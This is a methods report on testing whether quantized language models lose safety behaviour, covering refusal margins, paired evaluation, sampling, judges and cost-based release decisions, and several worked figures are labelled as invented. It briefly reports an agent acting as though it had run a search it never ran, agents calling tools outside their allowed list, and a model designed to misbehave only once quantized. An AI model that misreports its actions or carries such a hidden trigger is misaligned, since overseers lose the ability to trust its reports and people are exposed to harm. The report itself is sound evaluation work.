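The FDA's example is reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials showed that the established drug, streptokinase, reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower 95% confidence limit of 2.1. The agency used that lower limit as M1. It then required a new drug to keep at least half of that benefit, which made M2 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in deaths that large, and the agency approved the drug.

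Applying this rule directly to refusals would be far too lenient. In Kharinaev and colleagues' study, removing Llama 3.1 8B's refusal mechanism cut its share of safe replies by about 32 percentage points. If a deployer treated that drop as M1 and allowed half of it to be lost, the margin would be about 16 points. The European Medicines Agency warns against the same mistake in drug trials, where a large benefit over placebo doesn't make a large loss of that benefit acceptable.

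The FDA's guidance concerns effectiveness and makes no recommendations for testing safety. The European draft does cover safety, and its approach is closer to a deployer's problem. The aim is to rule out an unacceptably large increase in the risk of a harmful reaction, using a margin based on the increase that would be acceptable.

The two agencies differ on whether other benefits can justify a wider margin. The FDA allows a larger M2 if the new drug has shown an important advantage. Under the European draft, assumed advantages can't justify a wider margin at the planning stage, and are considered later, when benefits are weighed against risks. The savings from quantization are usually well known in advance, which favours the FDA's approach. But the savings go to the deployer and its users, while the harm may fall on other people. Setting the margin on safety grounds alone makes that trade-off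 explicit, and the deployer can still decide afterwards that the savings justify using a build that failed.

### How a poor test can pass a bad build

Errors that blur the difference between two models usually make a significant change harder to find, but in a non-inferiority test they make a pass more likely. The FDA warns that careless measurement or poor follow-up can produce a false finding of non-inferiority, and that correcting for it afterwards is usually impossible.

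Easy prompts can have this effect in a refusal test. Suppose the deployer in the worked example adds 1,000 blatantly harmful requests that both models refuse. The build still has 28 lost refusals and 20 gained, but the shift shrinks to −0.4 points and the 90% interval to about −1.0 to +0.2. The build now narrowly passes a one-point margin that it failed before, although the build itself is unchanged. A margin is meaningful only for a stated set of prompts, so the deployer has to set both together.

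A judge's mistakes can also help a build pass by making a fall look smaller than it is. With the earlier example's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95%, a true fall of 2.6 points would measure as just under 2 points.

Regulators use the term *assay sensitivity* for a trial's ability to detect a difference that exists. A three-arm trial can check it directly by including a placebo. A deployer testing a quantized model can do something similar by running a positive control, such as a version of the original model with weakened refusals, through the same prompts and judge. If the control also passes, the test isn't sensitive enough to show that the change from quantization is acceptably small. The control should be only somewhat worse than the margin allows, because a version without any refusals would be too easy to detect.

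Studies of other questions about language models have used such controls. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested whether models can report that someone has altered their internal computation, and they did no better than chance. To check that the method could detect success, Ferrara also tested a model trained to make such reports, which classified all 200 trials correctly. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ways of routing text through a model's sub-networks and included a router of a different design. Its 90% interval fell entirely on one side of zero, which showed that the measurements could distinguish different designs.

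### Reporting the smallest margin that the data support

The choice of margin is hard to justify. Campbell and Gustafson (2018) explain in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* that a margin that is too small leaves the test with little power, while one that is too large makes a claim of equivalence meaningless. A small change in the margin can also change the conclusion. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, five of ten pairs of models were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), and all ten were equivalent with a margin of 0.03.

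Reporting results at several margins shows this dependence. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a margin of five percentage points for comparing eight models and repeated the tests at three and seven. More directly, a deployer can report the smallest margin that the build would have passed, which is the limit of the confidence interval. In the worked example, the data rule out a fall of more than 1.94 points with 95% confidence. Ferrara's study also reports its null result this way, as an advantage over chance of less than 0.15 percentage points on its measure of discrimination.

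This is particularly useful when many organisations will use a publisher's build. A company running a public chatbot and one sorting internal documents may need different margins, but each can compare its own with the published limit. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) also questions whether a guarantee is useful if nobody can defend the margin it is tied to.

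The deployer still has to decide how large a change is acceptable. If a deployer sees a limit of 1.94 and then claims the margin was always two points, every build would pass, because a margin can always be set above the limit. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages setting or changing margins after seeing the data, because it is hard to show that the data didn't influence the choice. It also warns that drawing conclusions from the observed interval can raise the error rate when a trial tests several outcomes. With six 95% limits, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 30%, so a publisher who wants all six to hold at once needs wider intervals.

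### What published claims report

Singh audited 16 published claims of equivalence and found that none had a margin set in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number measured after the test, such as the percentage of the original model's accuracy that the quantized build kept. One vendor noted in its documentation that users might tolerate different losses of accuracy, but didn't name a tolerance of its own. Only three sources released any question-by-question results, and those were for different tasks from the ones their claims were based on.

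By Singh's calculation, ten of the eleven claims that gave enough information to assess were nevertheless based on enough questions for a two-point margin. The exception was the original GPTQ paper, which used 1,838 questions where the formula required 2,010. Singh treats this shortfall as uncertain because it disappears if slightly fewer answers flipped than the estimate assumed. True 80% power requires more questions than the formula gives. By that standard, the GPTQ test falls short throughout the middle half of the flip rates that Singh considered, while the other ten still have enough questions. Having enough questions means only that a test had a good chance of clearing an unchanged build, not that the build being tested would have passed.

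The audit has several limits. Its 16 sources are not a representative sample, and they concern accuracy and other measures of quality, not refusals. No source reported a flip rate, so Singh estimated each one from other models, using quantized models even for two claims about pruning, a different compression method. Language models extracted the details of each claim in two separate passes, and a person resolved the disagreements. The number of claims with too few questions changed from one to five, then four, then back to one as Singh revised how the audit's rules were interpreted. The findings about missing margins and missing results are firmer because they don't depend on the estimated flip rates.

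Singh proposes that anyone who claims a compressed model is equivalent to its original should:

1. declare a margin;
2. run the paired equivalence test at that margin;
3. report the flip rate beside the net change;
4. state how many questions the test used and how many it needed;
5. release the result for each question.

Singh applies this to a comparison of GPTQ and AWQ builds of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 mathematics problems. An ordinary report would give only the accuracies, 74.28% and 73.70%, which make the builds look interchangeable. The fuller report adds that 17.7% of the results differed between the builds, and that testing against a two-point margin would have needed 2,730 problems, or about 3,780 with the correction for power. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy, −2.2 to +1.3 points, extends past the two-point margin.

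For refusals, the standard should also require the publisher to report lost and gained refusals separately, identify the judge and its error rates, and report a null comparison. Releasing full replies to harmful requests could spread harmful content, so the publisher can instead release a list of prompt identifiers with a label for each model's reply. Others can use this list to repeat the paired test, but not to check the judge.

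## What does a paired evaluation on the deployer's own workload require?

A paired evaluation requires a sample of the deployer's own requests, the original and quantized models running in the configuration that users will get, and a plan written before anyone sees the results. Passing a test on public prompts shows only that the change is small for prompts like those, and the deployer's users may ask for different things.

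### Why general tests can miss the change

Most standard safety checks use short exchanges in which a model refuses a request or picks an answer from a list. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) added open-ended questions in eight languages, where a model could produce a stereotype unprompted. The quantized builds of Qwen3.6-27B all refused about 98% of harmful requests and scored about 97% on a multiple-choice bias test, but a judge model from a different developer found stereotypes in 24% to 27% of their open-ended answers.

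The table shows the share of open-ended answers that contained a stereotype at three levels of compression, from about 5 bits per weight to about 1. Ferrara used two sets of questions and had two judges score the answers to each set.

| Questions and judge | Least compressed | Middle | Most compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight languages, independent judge | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Eight languages, judge from the Qwen family | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |
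| Second set, independent judge | 13.5% | 23.0% | 37.6% |
| Second set, judge from the Qwen family | 3.5% | 21.9% | 24.9% |

These results don't establish that quantization caused the stereotypes. The table has no 16-bit column, so the original model may have produced nearly as many. Ferrara also warns that the trend with compression depends on the judge. On the eight-language set, the Qwen judge found a steady rise and the independent judge found a roughly flat rate, so he calls the rise provisional. On the second set, both judges found a rise, but the most compressed model was built separately, so only the first two columns are a fair comparison. Under both judges, the results show that a build can pass the usual checks and still write stereotypes that those checks never sample. A deployer whose users ask open-ended questions has to test both the original and the build on such questions.

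An overall bias score can also hide opposite changes for different social groups. In the paired replies that Hua and colleagues collected across all models, the share of biased answers on a multiple-choice test fell by 1.1% for questions about short people and rose by 1.6% for those about men. Across the builds of Qwen 2.5 14B, it fell by 10.3% for short people and rose by 7% for men. The largest changes for single builds were −14.1% and +18.6%, but these were the extremes among many combinations of group and build, so chance probably made them larger than the true changes.

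The rate of flipped replies depended on the task as well as the group. Among replies about men, 10.5% flipped on the multiple-choice test and 18% in multi-turn conversations, but only 2.1% when the model had to justify a biased statement. Hua and colleagues recommend testing the task that the model will do and reporting results by group. Their data are all in English, the replies were generated with greedy decoding, and the judge overcounted changes on some of the open-ended sets.

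Developers often evaluate a model at full precision, then release a compressed build and treat the evaluation as covering it. In the essay *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026), Ferrara argues that an evaluation is valid only for the file it was run on, and that rules which rely on evaluations should require developers to name the deployed configuration. This would be a small burden on developers. A deployer could then tell whether a published result covers its build, but not whether the result covers its users' requests.

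Some direct evidence suggests that real traffic predicts behaviour better than hand-picked hard prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took logged ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. Among types of misbehaviour whose real rate later changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming no change. The study compared successive models, and a quantized build probably differs less from its original than one release does from the next. Real traffic should therefore make a deployer's test more relevant, but it probably won't make small shifts easy to find.

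### Fixing the configuration

Before sampling any prompts, the deployer should record everything that can affect a reply, including the details in this table.

| What to fix | Example of why it matters |
|---|---|
| The weights file, by checksum | Two builds with the same 2-bit label had 2.8 and 2.2 bits per weight when Ferrara measured them |
| Software and hardware | The processors in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* could not compute in FP8, so its FP8 builds ran with 16-bit activations |
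| Precision of the key-value cache | Rounding the cache alone can turn refusals into compliance |
| Chat template and system prompt | Llama's template inserts the current date, which Kaya had to hold constant |
| Reasoning mode | Reasoning before answering roughly halved the stereotype rate in Ferrara's Qwen builds but barely changed it in Gemma |
| Tools, filters and sampling settings | A limit on retries can decide whether an error becomes a failure |

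A checksum identifies the file but not how the computer runs it. Ferrara points out that the same file can run at different precision in different software. A checksum also doesn't show that the file is trustworthy, and testing on a sample of ordinary traffic may not reveal that someone designed the model to misbehave only once quantized.

The original model should run with the same prompts, tools and sampling settings as the quantized build. Deployers often change several things at once, such as adopting a 4-bit build with an 8-bit cache. To decide whether to release that combination, the deployer should compare it as a whole with the original in its evaluated configuration. If the combination fails, the deployer can do another run that changes only the weights to find out whether the weights or the cache caused the problem.

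### Sampling the workload

The simplest sample is a random draw of user messages from recent logs, each with the conversation that preceded it. Recent logs are probably better than old ones, because Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more over one model's life than between one model and the next, although changes to system prompts during that time may explain part of this.

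A random sample contains few of the requests that matter most. The deployer in the earlier example of margins receives 5,000 requests for insulting jokes, 2,000 for help with fraud and 400 for help with poisons each month. A random sample of 1,200 would include about 65 requests about poisons. The deployer can instead test 400 of each type and correct for the imbalance afterwards. The results below are invented.

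| Type of request | Share of harmful traffic | Tested | Refusals lost / gained | Shift in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting jokes | 67.6% | 400 | 14 / 12 | −0.5 (−3.0 to +2.0) |
| Help with fraud | 27.0% | 400 | 10 / 6 | −1.0 (−3.0 to +1.0) |
| Help with poisons | 5.4% | 400 | 14 / 2 | −3.0 (−4.9 to −1.1) |

Adding up the counts gives 38 losses and 20 gains in 1,200 prompts, a shift of −1.5 points. That figure is wrong for the deployer's traffic because it gives poisons a third of the weight. To correct it, the deployer multiplies each shift by that type's share of real traffic:

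weighted shift = 0.676 × (−0.5) + 0.270 × (−1.0) + 0.054 × (−3.0) ≈ −0.8 points

The variance of the weighted shift is found by multiplying each type's variance by the square of its share and adding the results. Here the standard error is 0.9 points, compared with about 0.7 for a sample of the same size that matched the traffic. The deployer has accepted a less precise average to get a more precise estimate for poisons. With only 65 poison prompts and the same rates, the interval for poisons would have run from about −7.8 to +1.8, so the loss would have been inconclusive.

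The weighted average shouldn't replace the separate results. A fall of 3 points on 400 monthly requests about poisons means about 12 extra harmful answers a month, but the deployer in that example was willing to accept only one.

The shares also have to be accurate. Deployers usually find risky requests with a classifier, which will miss some. Suppose it flags these 7,400 requests out of 100,000 and misses another 300. A test of 1,000 unflagged requests would include about three of the missed ones, each representing about 93 real requests. The deployer therefore needs to sample unflagged traffic too, but should expect a very uncertain estimate from it.

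### Tasks that a sample should include

To measure over-refusal, the sample needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose. They should match harmful requests in style as well as subject, because Kaya's 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B produced extra refusals only when harmless requests were written like jailbreaks.

Long inputs and long replies can reveal problems that short ones don't. Kaya found that an MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B continued past the end of its reply and wrote the user's next message in 10.5% of replies to 200 harmless prompts. The original model and its other tested builds did this in none of their replies. In a chat product, the model could then act on an instruction that no user gave. A test that cut replies off early or labelled only their opening would probably miss this.

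If users write in several languages, the sample should include each of them. Real requests are best, but their topics also differ between languages. To separate the effect of language from that of topic, Ferrara had a language model translate the same 40 English requests into seven other languages, then translated them back to look for changes in meaning. A deployer could do the same with a few hundred of its own requests and ask native speakers to check the translations.

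For conversations of several turns, the deployer can give the original and quantized models the same logged history and compare their next replies. This keeps the comparison paired, but the quantized model then continues a conversation another model wrote. If it tends to give way gradually over ten turns, the test may miss this when the original stood firm in the logged history. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful gain in accuracy from simulating more turns, but their experiments on this were preliminary and used much larger models. A smaller test in which each model holds a whole conversation with the same simulated user would help check for this gradual change.

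### Running both models

Both models should answer every prompt several times at the temperature that users will get. The deployer then analyses the average score for each prompt, so 300 prompts with ten replies each count as 300 observations.

Messages from one conversation are not independent, and neither are near-identical requests from one customer, so the deployer should group such prompts and use the clustered standard error. Prejzner counted only 54 distinct inputs among the 67 tasks in his main test. Even at temperature zero, only 100 of 180 pairs of runs on the same prompt produced the same text, and 43 of the other 80 pairs differed from the first step.

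It helps to alternate between the two models instead of running all of one and then all of the other. Otherwise a software update or a change in server load halfway through could affect only one of them.

The deployer should run the null comparisons described earlier on the same prompts, including at least a rerun of the original and preferably an 8-bit build as well. If the original is already in use, the deployer can also have it answer logged conversations again in the test environment and compare the new replies with the ones users received. A difference in the rates between the two sets of replies suggests that the test doesn't reproduce real conditions.

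Such differences between the test and the real environment caused most of Williams and colleagues' largest errors. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator, while behaving as if it had run a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The real rate was 35.2. Without these mismatches, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. In a paired comparison, a mismatch affects both models and partly cancels out. But if a tool doesn't work in the test, neither model can misuse it, so the comparison will show no shift in misuse even if there would be one in real use.

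### Labelling the replies

Whoever labels the replies, whether a person or a judge model, should not know which model wrote them. Model names, file names and any formatting specific to one program should be removed, and the two replies should be shown in random order. Even then, an experienced reader may recognise a quantized model by its repetitive text. Showing the replies side by side can also encourage the labeller to look for differences, so labelling them separately is safer when there is time.

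People can't read thousands of replies, but they can check the ones that affect the result most. Kaya did this in two stages, reading every flip the judge had found and a random sample of the agreements, and weighting each sampled pair by the number of pairs it represented.

In the worked example, which uses invented results for 1,000 harmful prompts, the judge found 28 lost refusals, 20 gained refusals and 952 agreements. Suppose people read all 48 flips and 200 of the agreements. Each sampled agreement then counts for 952 / 200 = 4.76 prompts.

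| Pairs | Human finding | Lost refusals | Gained refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 flips, all read | 5 were not flips | 25 | 18 |
| 952 agreements, 200 read | The judge missed 2 lost refusals | 2 × 4.76 = 9.5 | 0 |
| Total | | 34.5 | 18 |

The shift is now −1.65 points instead of −0.8, mostly because of two replies. Reading only the flips would have given −0.7 and missed the problem. The new estimate is less certain, however, with a standard error of about 0.9 points, up from about 0.7. If people had read only 25 agreements, each would have counted for 38 prompts, and a single missed refusal would have moved the result by 3.8 points. When agreements greatly outnumber flips, most of the human effort should therefore go to the agreements.

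At least two people should label some of the same replies so the deployer can see how often they disagree. Ferrara had two independent judge models label 160 open-ended answers for stereotypes, and they agreed on 85%. With that much disagreement, a shift of one or two points would be hard to interpret.

### Writing the plan

The deployer should write down the main decisions before either model answers the test prompts:

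- the primary outcome, such as the weighted refusal rate on harmful requests, and any dangerous subjects that get their own result;
- a margin for each outcome, with over-refusal separate;
- the number of prompts of each type, from the sample-size formula, and the number of replies to each;
- the judge, its instructions and the plan for human labels;
- how to count crashes, empty replies and gibberish;
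- what to do if the null comparison shifts or the judge turns out to be unreliable.

A pilot on separate prompts should come first, because scoring errors are easier to fix before the plan is final. In an early version of Prejzner's test, some correct answers had awkward decimals, so a model that rounded an intermediate step failed even though its method was right. Performance seemed to drop sharply between 4 and 3 bits, with a p-value of 0.02. After he fixed those answers, the drop was no longer significant, and only the collapse between 3 and 2 bits remained.

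The plan also has to be feasible. Kaya planned to label 100 more agreements if the judge agreed too little with the human labels. That happened for two of the three models, but Kaya never did the extra labelling. The paper discloses this, and a deployer's records should also disclose any departure from the plan. Kaya kept the plan as dated entries in a private code repository, which is enough for an internal decision. A publisher making a public claim should deposit the plan with an outside registry so that others can check its date.

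### When an agent's runs diverge

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling software tools and acting on the results. A paired comparison gives both models the same starting point, but their situations may soon differ. *SteerDistill* (2026), which trains quantized agents to correct their errors, gives the example of an agent that tries to read a file before entering the folder that contains it. After one model makes that mistake, the two models' tenth steps are responses to different situations.

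The comparison can still use whole tasks as its unit. The deployer starts both models from the same state, runs each task several times, and compares how often each model completes it or does something harmful on the way. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* did this for customer-service agents on 114 tasks in each of two settings, with four runs per task. It kept the simulated customer at full precision so that only the agent changed, and it treated the four runs of each task as one group.

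That study also shows why the final outcome isn't enough. In telephone support, the 4-bit build of Gemma-4-31B completed 65.4% of tasks and the original 66.7%. But 38.3% of the 4-bit build's tool calls went to tools outside its list, compared with 19.5% for the original. Nearly all of those tools could be operated only by the customer. The completion rate hardly changed because the benchmark allowed ten failed calls per run and the agent usually had time to recover. If a run had counted as a failure after more than two failed calls, the gap between the models would have been 16.7 points. That figure is recalculated from recorded runs, not measured in a new test, and none of the other nine combinations of model and setting showed a similar hidden gap. A deployer should log every step and set the number of allowed errors to match its product, since an agent that sends payments, for example,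 may get no second attempt.

To find out where the models differ, the deployer can also save the state of a run at several points and have both models choose the next action from each. *SteerDistill* does something similar in training, restoring the context from just before an error. These comparisons are properly paired, but they don't show how errors accumulate over a run. The saved states should come from both models' runs, because the quantized build may reach states that the original never does.

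Neither model should act on live systems during the test, because it could cause the harm that the deployer wants to measure. The simplest alternative is a sandbox with copies of the files. When the tools depend on outside services, another language model can imitate their responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on coding tasks and asked a model to tell real runs from imitations. It mistook the imitation for the real run 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitator had access to the code, the original run, past tool responses and read-only services. That set-up takes more engineering than many deployers can manage.

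### No access to the original

Some deployers choose a quantized build because they can't run the original. Renting larger hardware for a few days is often the best solution, since the deployer needs the original only for the test. A hosted version may also work, but the host could be running a quantized build itself, so the deployer should ask the host to confirm the model's precision in writing.

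An 8-bit build is the next best reference after the original model. Its refusal rate is usually close to the original's, but the comparison will miss any change that both builds share. If a publisher has released per-prompt labels for the original, the deployer can run the quantized build being tested on the same prompts with the same judge. That gives a paired result on the publisher's prompts, not on the deployer's workload.

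Without a reference, the deployer can only measure how often the build fails and compare that rate with an absolute limit. This can't show whether quantization made the model less safe, as in Ferrara's stereotype results. But it may be enough to decide whether to use the build, because users are exposed to all of its failures, whether or not quantization caused them.

### Restricted logs and too little traffic

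Privacy rules may prevent the deployer from using some or all of its logs. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who had allowed their data to improve models, and removed identifying details automatically. They also excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The result represents only the remaining traffic, and people who opt out may ask for different things. A deployer under similar rules can run the test where the logs are stored and export only labels and counts. The judge then has to run there too, because sending conversations to an outside judge would disclose them.

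If nobody may reuse the logs, staff can write new requests that match the logs' counts for each type and language. Another substitute is public conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated their predictions with WildChat, a collection of public chats from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but weak. WildChat's conversations also come from ChatGPT users, so they may suit a general assistant much better than a specialised product.

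A new or small product may have too few requests of any kind. With 150 real harmful requests and 4.8% of labels flipping, an unchanged build needs a margin of at least 4.4 points to have an 80% chance of passing. Writing ten variants of each request gives 1,500 prompts but only 150 independent groups, so the gain is small if the variants tend to flip together. New requests on different subjects help more. The deployer should report results from real and invented requests separately, because a shift that appears only in the invented ones may have little relevance to its users.

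### The model alone or with its filters?

Many products use filters to block harmful requests or replies. Testing the whole system gives the best estimate of what users will see, but the filters make changes in the model harder to detect. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers to 5.0% of harmful requests, the quantized build does so for 5.8%, and a filter blocks 90% of harmful answers from both. Users would then see harmful answers to 0.50% and 0.58% of these requests. The difference shrinks from 0.8 to 0.08 percentage points, and detecting it would take at least ten times as many prompts.

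Testing the model alone is therefore the more sensitive way to find out whether quantization changed it. But that test can't show whether the filter works equally well on both models. If the filter blocked 90% of the original's harmful answers and only 80% of the build's, perhaps because the build's are worded differently, the rate of harmful answers reaching users would more than double, from 0.50% to 1.16%, although the model itself had become only slightly worse.

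Deployers can get results with and without the filter from one set of replies by labelling each reply first and then passing it through the filter. They should also run the filter on replies to the harmless requests, where it may block useful answers. If the filter is itself a quantized model, it needs its own comparison with the unquantized version.

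## How should a deployer decide when the evidence stays inconclusive?

A deployer should estimate how bad each mistake would be and choose the response with the lowest expected loss. For harms too severe or permanent to weigh against savings, the deployer should set a fixed limit instead. The deployer usually has several options between releasing a build to everyone and rejecting it, and running another test is sometimes better than any of them.

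### What the two mistakes cost

If a deployer wrongly concludes that a quantized model is safe, the model will give harmful answers. The number of harmful answers depends on how many harmful requests the deployer receives, and the damage depends on what people ask for.

If a deployer withholds a quantized model unnecessarily, users are left with the original, which is slower and more expensive to run because it needs more hardware. Some people also lose the ability to run the model at all. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 4.5 in a typical 4-bit version, so many laptops can run only the 4-bit version. Someone who can run a model at home can ask about an illness without sending the question to a company. If the deployer responds to doubt with stricter filters, some people with legitimate requests get no answer.

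Rejecting a build also doesn't guarantee that people will use something safer. Kaya notes that third parties often make 4-bit copies with a single command, so if a publisher of open weights withholds a tested build, users may turn to an untested one.

### Why a 5% threshold doesn't weigh them

In the worked example with 1,000 harmful prompts, the one-sided p-value was 0.16. It would be the same whether the lost refusals concerned rude jokes or poisons, and whether the build saved $200 a month or $20,000. Kübler and colleagues use the 5% level in their own tests but say it has "no deeper meaning" and is simply the usual choice.

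A simplified decision shows what a threshold would have to take into account. Suppose the build is either harmfully worse or unchanged. Let *p* be the probability that it is worse, *H* the net loss from releasing it if it is, and *R* the loss from rejecting it if it isn't. Releasing it has the lower expected cost if:

*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *R*, which means *p* < *R* / (*R* + *H*)

If the two losses, *H* and *R*, are equal, the deployer should release the build unless it is more likely than not to be worse. The threshold falls to 5% if *H* is 19 times *R*, and to 0.1% if *H* is 999 times *R*. A 5% threshold therefore suits only one ratio of losses, and it would have to apply to *p*, which is a different quantity from the p-value.

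### A worked example of expected cost

Real shifts vary in size, so it is more useful to estimate the expected number of extra harmful answers. Suppose the deployer in the worked example receives 10,000 harmful requests a month and every lost refusal produces a harmful answer. The measured 0.8-point fall in the refusal rate would mean about 80 extra harmful answers a month, with a 95% interval from 56 fewer to 216 more. Suppose also the quantized build saves $20,000 a month.

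expected net benefit = savings − expected extra harmful answers × cost of each

At the estimated shift, the build breaks even if a harmful answer costs $20,000 / 80 = $250. At the upper end of the interval, it breaks even at $20,000 / 216, or about $93. A deployer who puts the cost below $93 can release the build with little worry about the uncertainty. If the cost is above $250, the original is the better choice at the estimated shift. If it is between $93 and $250, the build is the better choice at the estimated shift, but releasing it would be the wrong decision if the true shift were near the upper end.

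When costs are proportional to the number of harmful answers, the best choice depends only on the average number, not on the width of the interval. But that average depends on earlier evidence. Combining the test with the neutral prior from the earlier Bayesian example gives 78 extra harmful answers, which hardly changes the break-even cost. The suspicious prior, centred on a four-point fall, gives 114 and lowers the break-even cost to about $175.

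The same calculation should also include over-refusal. If the build refused 100 more harmless requests a month and each refusal cost users $20, the net savings would fall to $18,000 and the break-even cost to $225.

A single price per harmful answer is too crude when requests differ in severity. The next table uses the shifts from the earlier example and invented prices for three types of request.

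| Type of request | Extra harmful answers per month | Cost of each | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting jokes | 25 | $2 | $50 |
| Help with fraud | 20 | $300 | $6,000 |
| Help with poisons | 12 | $5,000 | $60,000 |

Requests about poisons account for about a fifth of the extra answers and 91% of the cost. If this build also saved $20,000 a month, releasing it for all requests would lose about $46,000. Releasing it for all requests except those about poisons would gain about $14,000.

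### Where expected cost stops being useful

The weakest number in that table is the $5,000 for help with poisons. Suppose the worst outcome is a mass poisoning that does $1 billion in harm. If one answer in a million leads to it, the expected harm is $1,000 per answer. If one in 10,000 does, it is $100,000. The decision depends on this rate, which a refusal test doesn't measure.

Some losses also can't be offset by savings in other months. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, lists features that make a risk more serious at the scale of a whole society, including harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse, harm that spreads faster than anyone can respond, and harm that a few people can cause. For subjects with these features, the deployer should set a limit on the loss of refusals and apply it however large the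 savings are. The deployer should accept that this limit will sometimes rule out a harmless build.

Expected-cost calculations also go wrong when they leave out costs that fall on other people. Suppose each harmful answer does $400 of damage, but only $50 of that falls on the deployer, through complaints and lost customers. The deployer's own expected cost is $4,000 a month, which is well below the savings, but the full cost is $32,000, which is well above them. The same problem can lead to unnecessary restriction. A publisher that gives its builds away loses almost nothing by withholding one, while the people who would have used it lose a great deal. In both cases, the calculation should include everyone's losses.

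Other harms, such as a stereotype in a reply to a job applicant, have no obvious price. The break-even figure still helps, because the deployer can ask whether it would spend $250 to prevent one more such reply. People who couldn't agree on a price may still agree that the answer is clearly yes or clearly no.

### When another test is worth its price

A further test has value only if it could change the decision. The most it can be worth is the value of certainty: the average gain from learning the true shift and switching whenever the current choice turns out to be wrong. If a normal curve describes the uncertainty, it is:

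value of certainty = *k* × σ × [φ(*z*) − *z* × (1 − Φ(*z*))]

Here *k* is the cost of one harmful answer and σ is the standard error, which is 69 answers a month in the example. The break-even number of extra answers is $20,000 / *k*, and *z* is the distance between that number and the estimate of 80, in standard errors. φ is the height of the standard normal curve at *z*, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve that lies below *z*.

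The table's last column gives the value of 3,000 more prompts of the same kind, which would halve the standard error. The figures do not account for evidence from before the test.

| Cost of one harmful answer | Better choice now | Chance that it is wrong | Value of certainty per month | Value of 3,000 more prompts per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Release | Almost none | $0 | $0 |
| $200 | Release | 39% | $3,750 | $3,050 |
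| $300 | Reject | 42% | $6,440 | $5,350 |
| $1,000 | Reject | 19% | $7,390 | $4,990 |

At $50, every plausible shift leads to the same decision, so the deployer has no reason to test further even though the result is statistically inconclusive. At $200, a $10,000 test would pay for itself in a little over three months, so it would waste money if the deployer planned to replace the model in two months.

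At $1,000, the test's value comes from the chance that the build is almost unchanged or even safer than the original, so that rejecting it would be a mistake. A deployer with good reason to think this unlikely should value the test less. During the test, the deployer can keep the build in service at $200 but should run the original at $300.

Testing more prompts doesn't correct a biased judge or an unrepresentative sample. If those are the main doubts, the money is better spent on human labels or requests from real traffic. A deployer who also wants to pass a margin test should run the new prompts as a separate, planned test.

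### Options between release and rejection

| Response | How it limits harm | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | It doesn't | Any extra harmful answers |
| 8-bit build | Smaller rounding errors | Nearly twice the memory of a 4-bit build |
| Different 4-bit build | May avoid the shift | Another full test |
| Limits by use | Keeps the build away from dangerous requests | Running the original as well |
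| Added filter | Blocks some harmful answers | Blocks some harmless ones and uses computing |
| Staged release | Limits how many people the build reaches at first | Delayed savings |
| Rejection | Removes any harm that the build adds | All the savings, and access for some users |

An 8-bit build is the simplest compromise if it fits in memory. Kaya's 8-bit format used 8.5 bits per weight, so an 8-billion-weight model would need about 8.5 gigabytes. That is about half the size of the original but too large for a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory.

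Trying several 4-bit builds and keeping the one with the best score biases that score in the build's favor. Suppose five builds are equally safe and each measured shift has an independent standard error of 0.69 points. The best of the five will seem about 0.8 points safer than it is, on average, which would be enough to hide the fall in the worked example. The deployer should retest the chosen build on new prompts before relying on its score.

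Limits by use work well when most of the expected cost comes from a few subjects. The deployer with three types of request could send any request that seems to concern poisons to the original model. If its classifier caught 90% of them, about 1.2 extra harmful answers a month would remain, at a cost of $6,000. Jokes and fraud would bring the total to about $12,000, leaving almost $8,000 of the savings to keep the original available. If the classifier wrongly flagged a nurse's question about a fatal dose, the nurse would still get an answer from the more expensive original, whereas blocking would leave the question unanswered.

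A filter that blocks replies is easier to add. Suppose the filter from the earlier example, which blocks 90% of harmful answers from either model, also blocks 0.5% of replies to harmless requests. A deployer that receives 90,000 harmless requests a month would then leave about 450 unanswered, whichever model it uses. If the filter is worth having on the quantized build, it was probably worth having on the original too, so a small doubt about quantization is a weak reason to add one to the build alone.

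Filters and limits on use work only while the deployer controls the system. Anyone who downloads a build can remove its filter, and a licence that forbids certain uses is hard to enforce on someone's own computer. A publisher of downloadable builds therefore has fewer options than a company that runs a chatbot and has to rely more on testing before release.

### Staged release and slow detection

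In a staged release, the deployer gives the build to a small share of users, watches the results and expands access if nothing goes wrong. This protects well against a large failure that the test missed, but it is a slow way to settle doubt about a small shift.

Suppose the build serves a tenth of users, who make 1,000 harmful requests a month, and the original serves the rest. The original gives harmful answers to 5.0% of harmful requests and the build to 5.8%. Different users talk to each model, so the comparison is unpaired. Even with correct labels on every reply, the build would need about 5,800 harmful requests, or nearly six months of traffic, for a one-sided test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. During that time, the build would give about 46 more harmful answers than the original would have. If the build was in fact no more harmful than the original, the deployer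 would have given up about $18,000 a month in savings.

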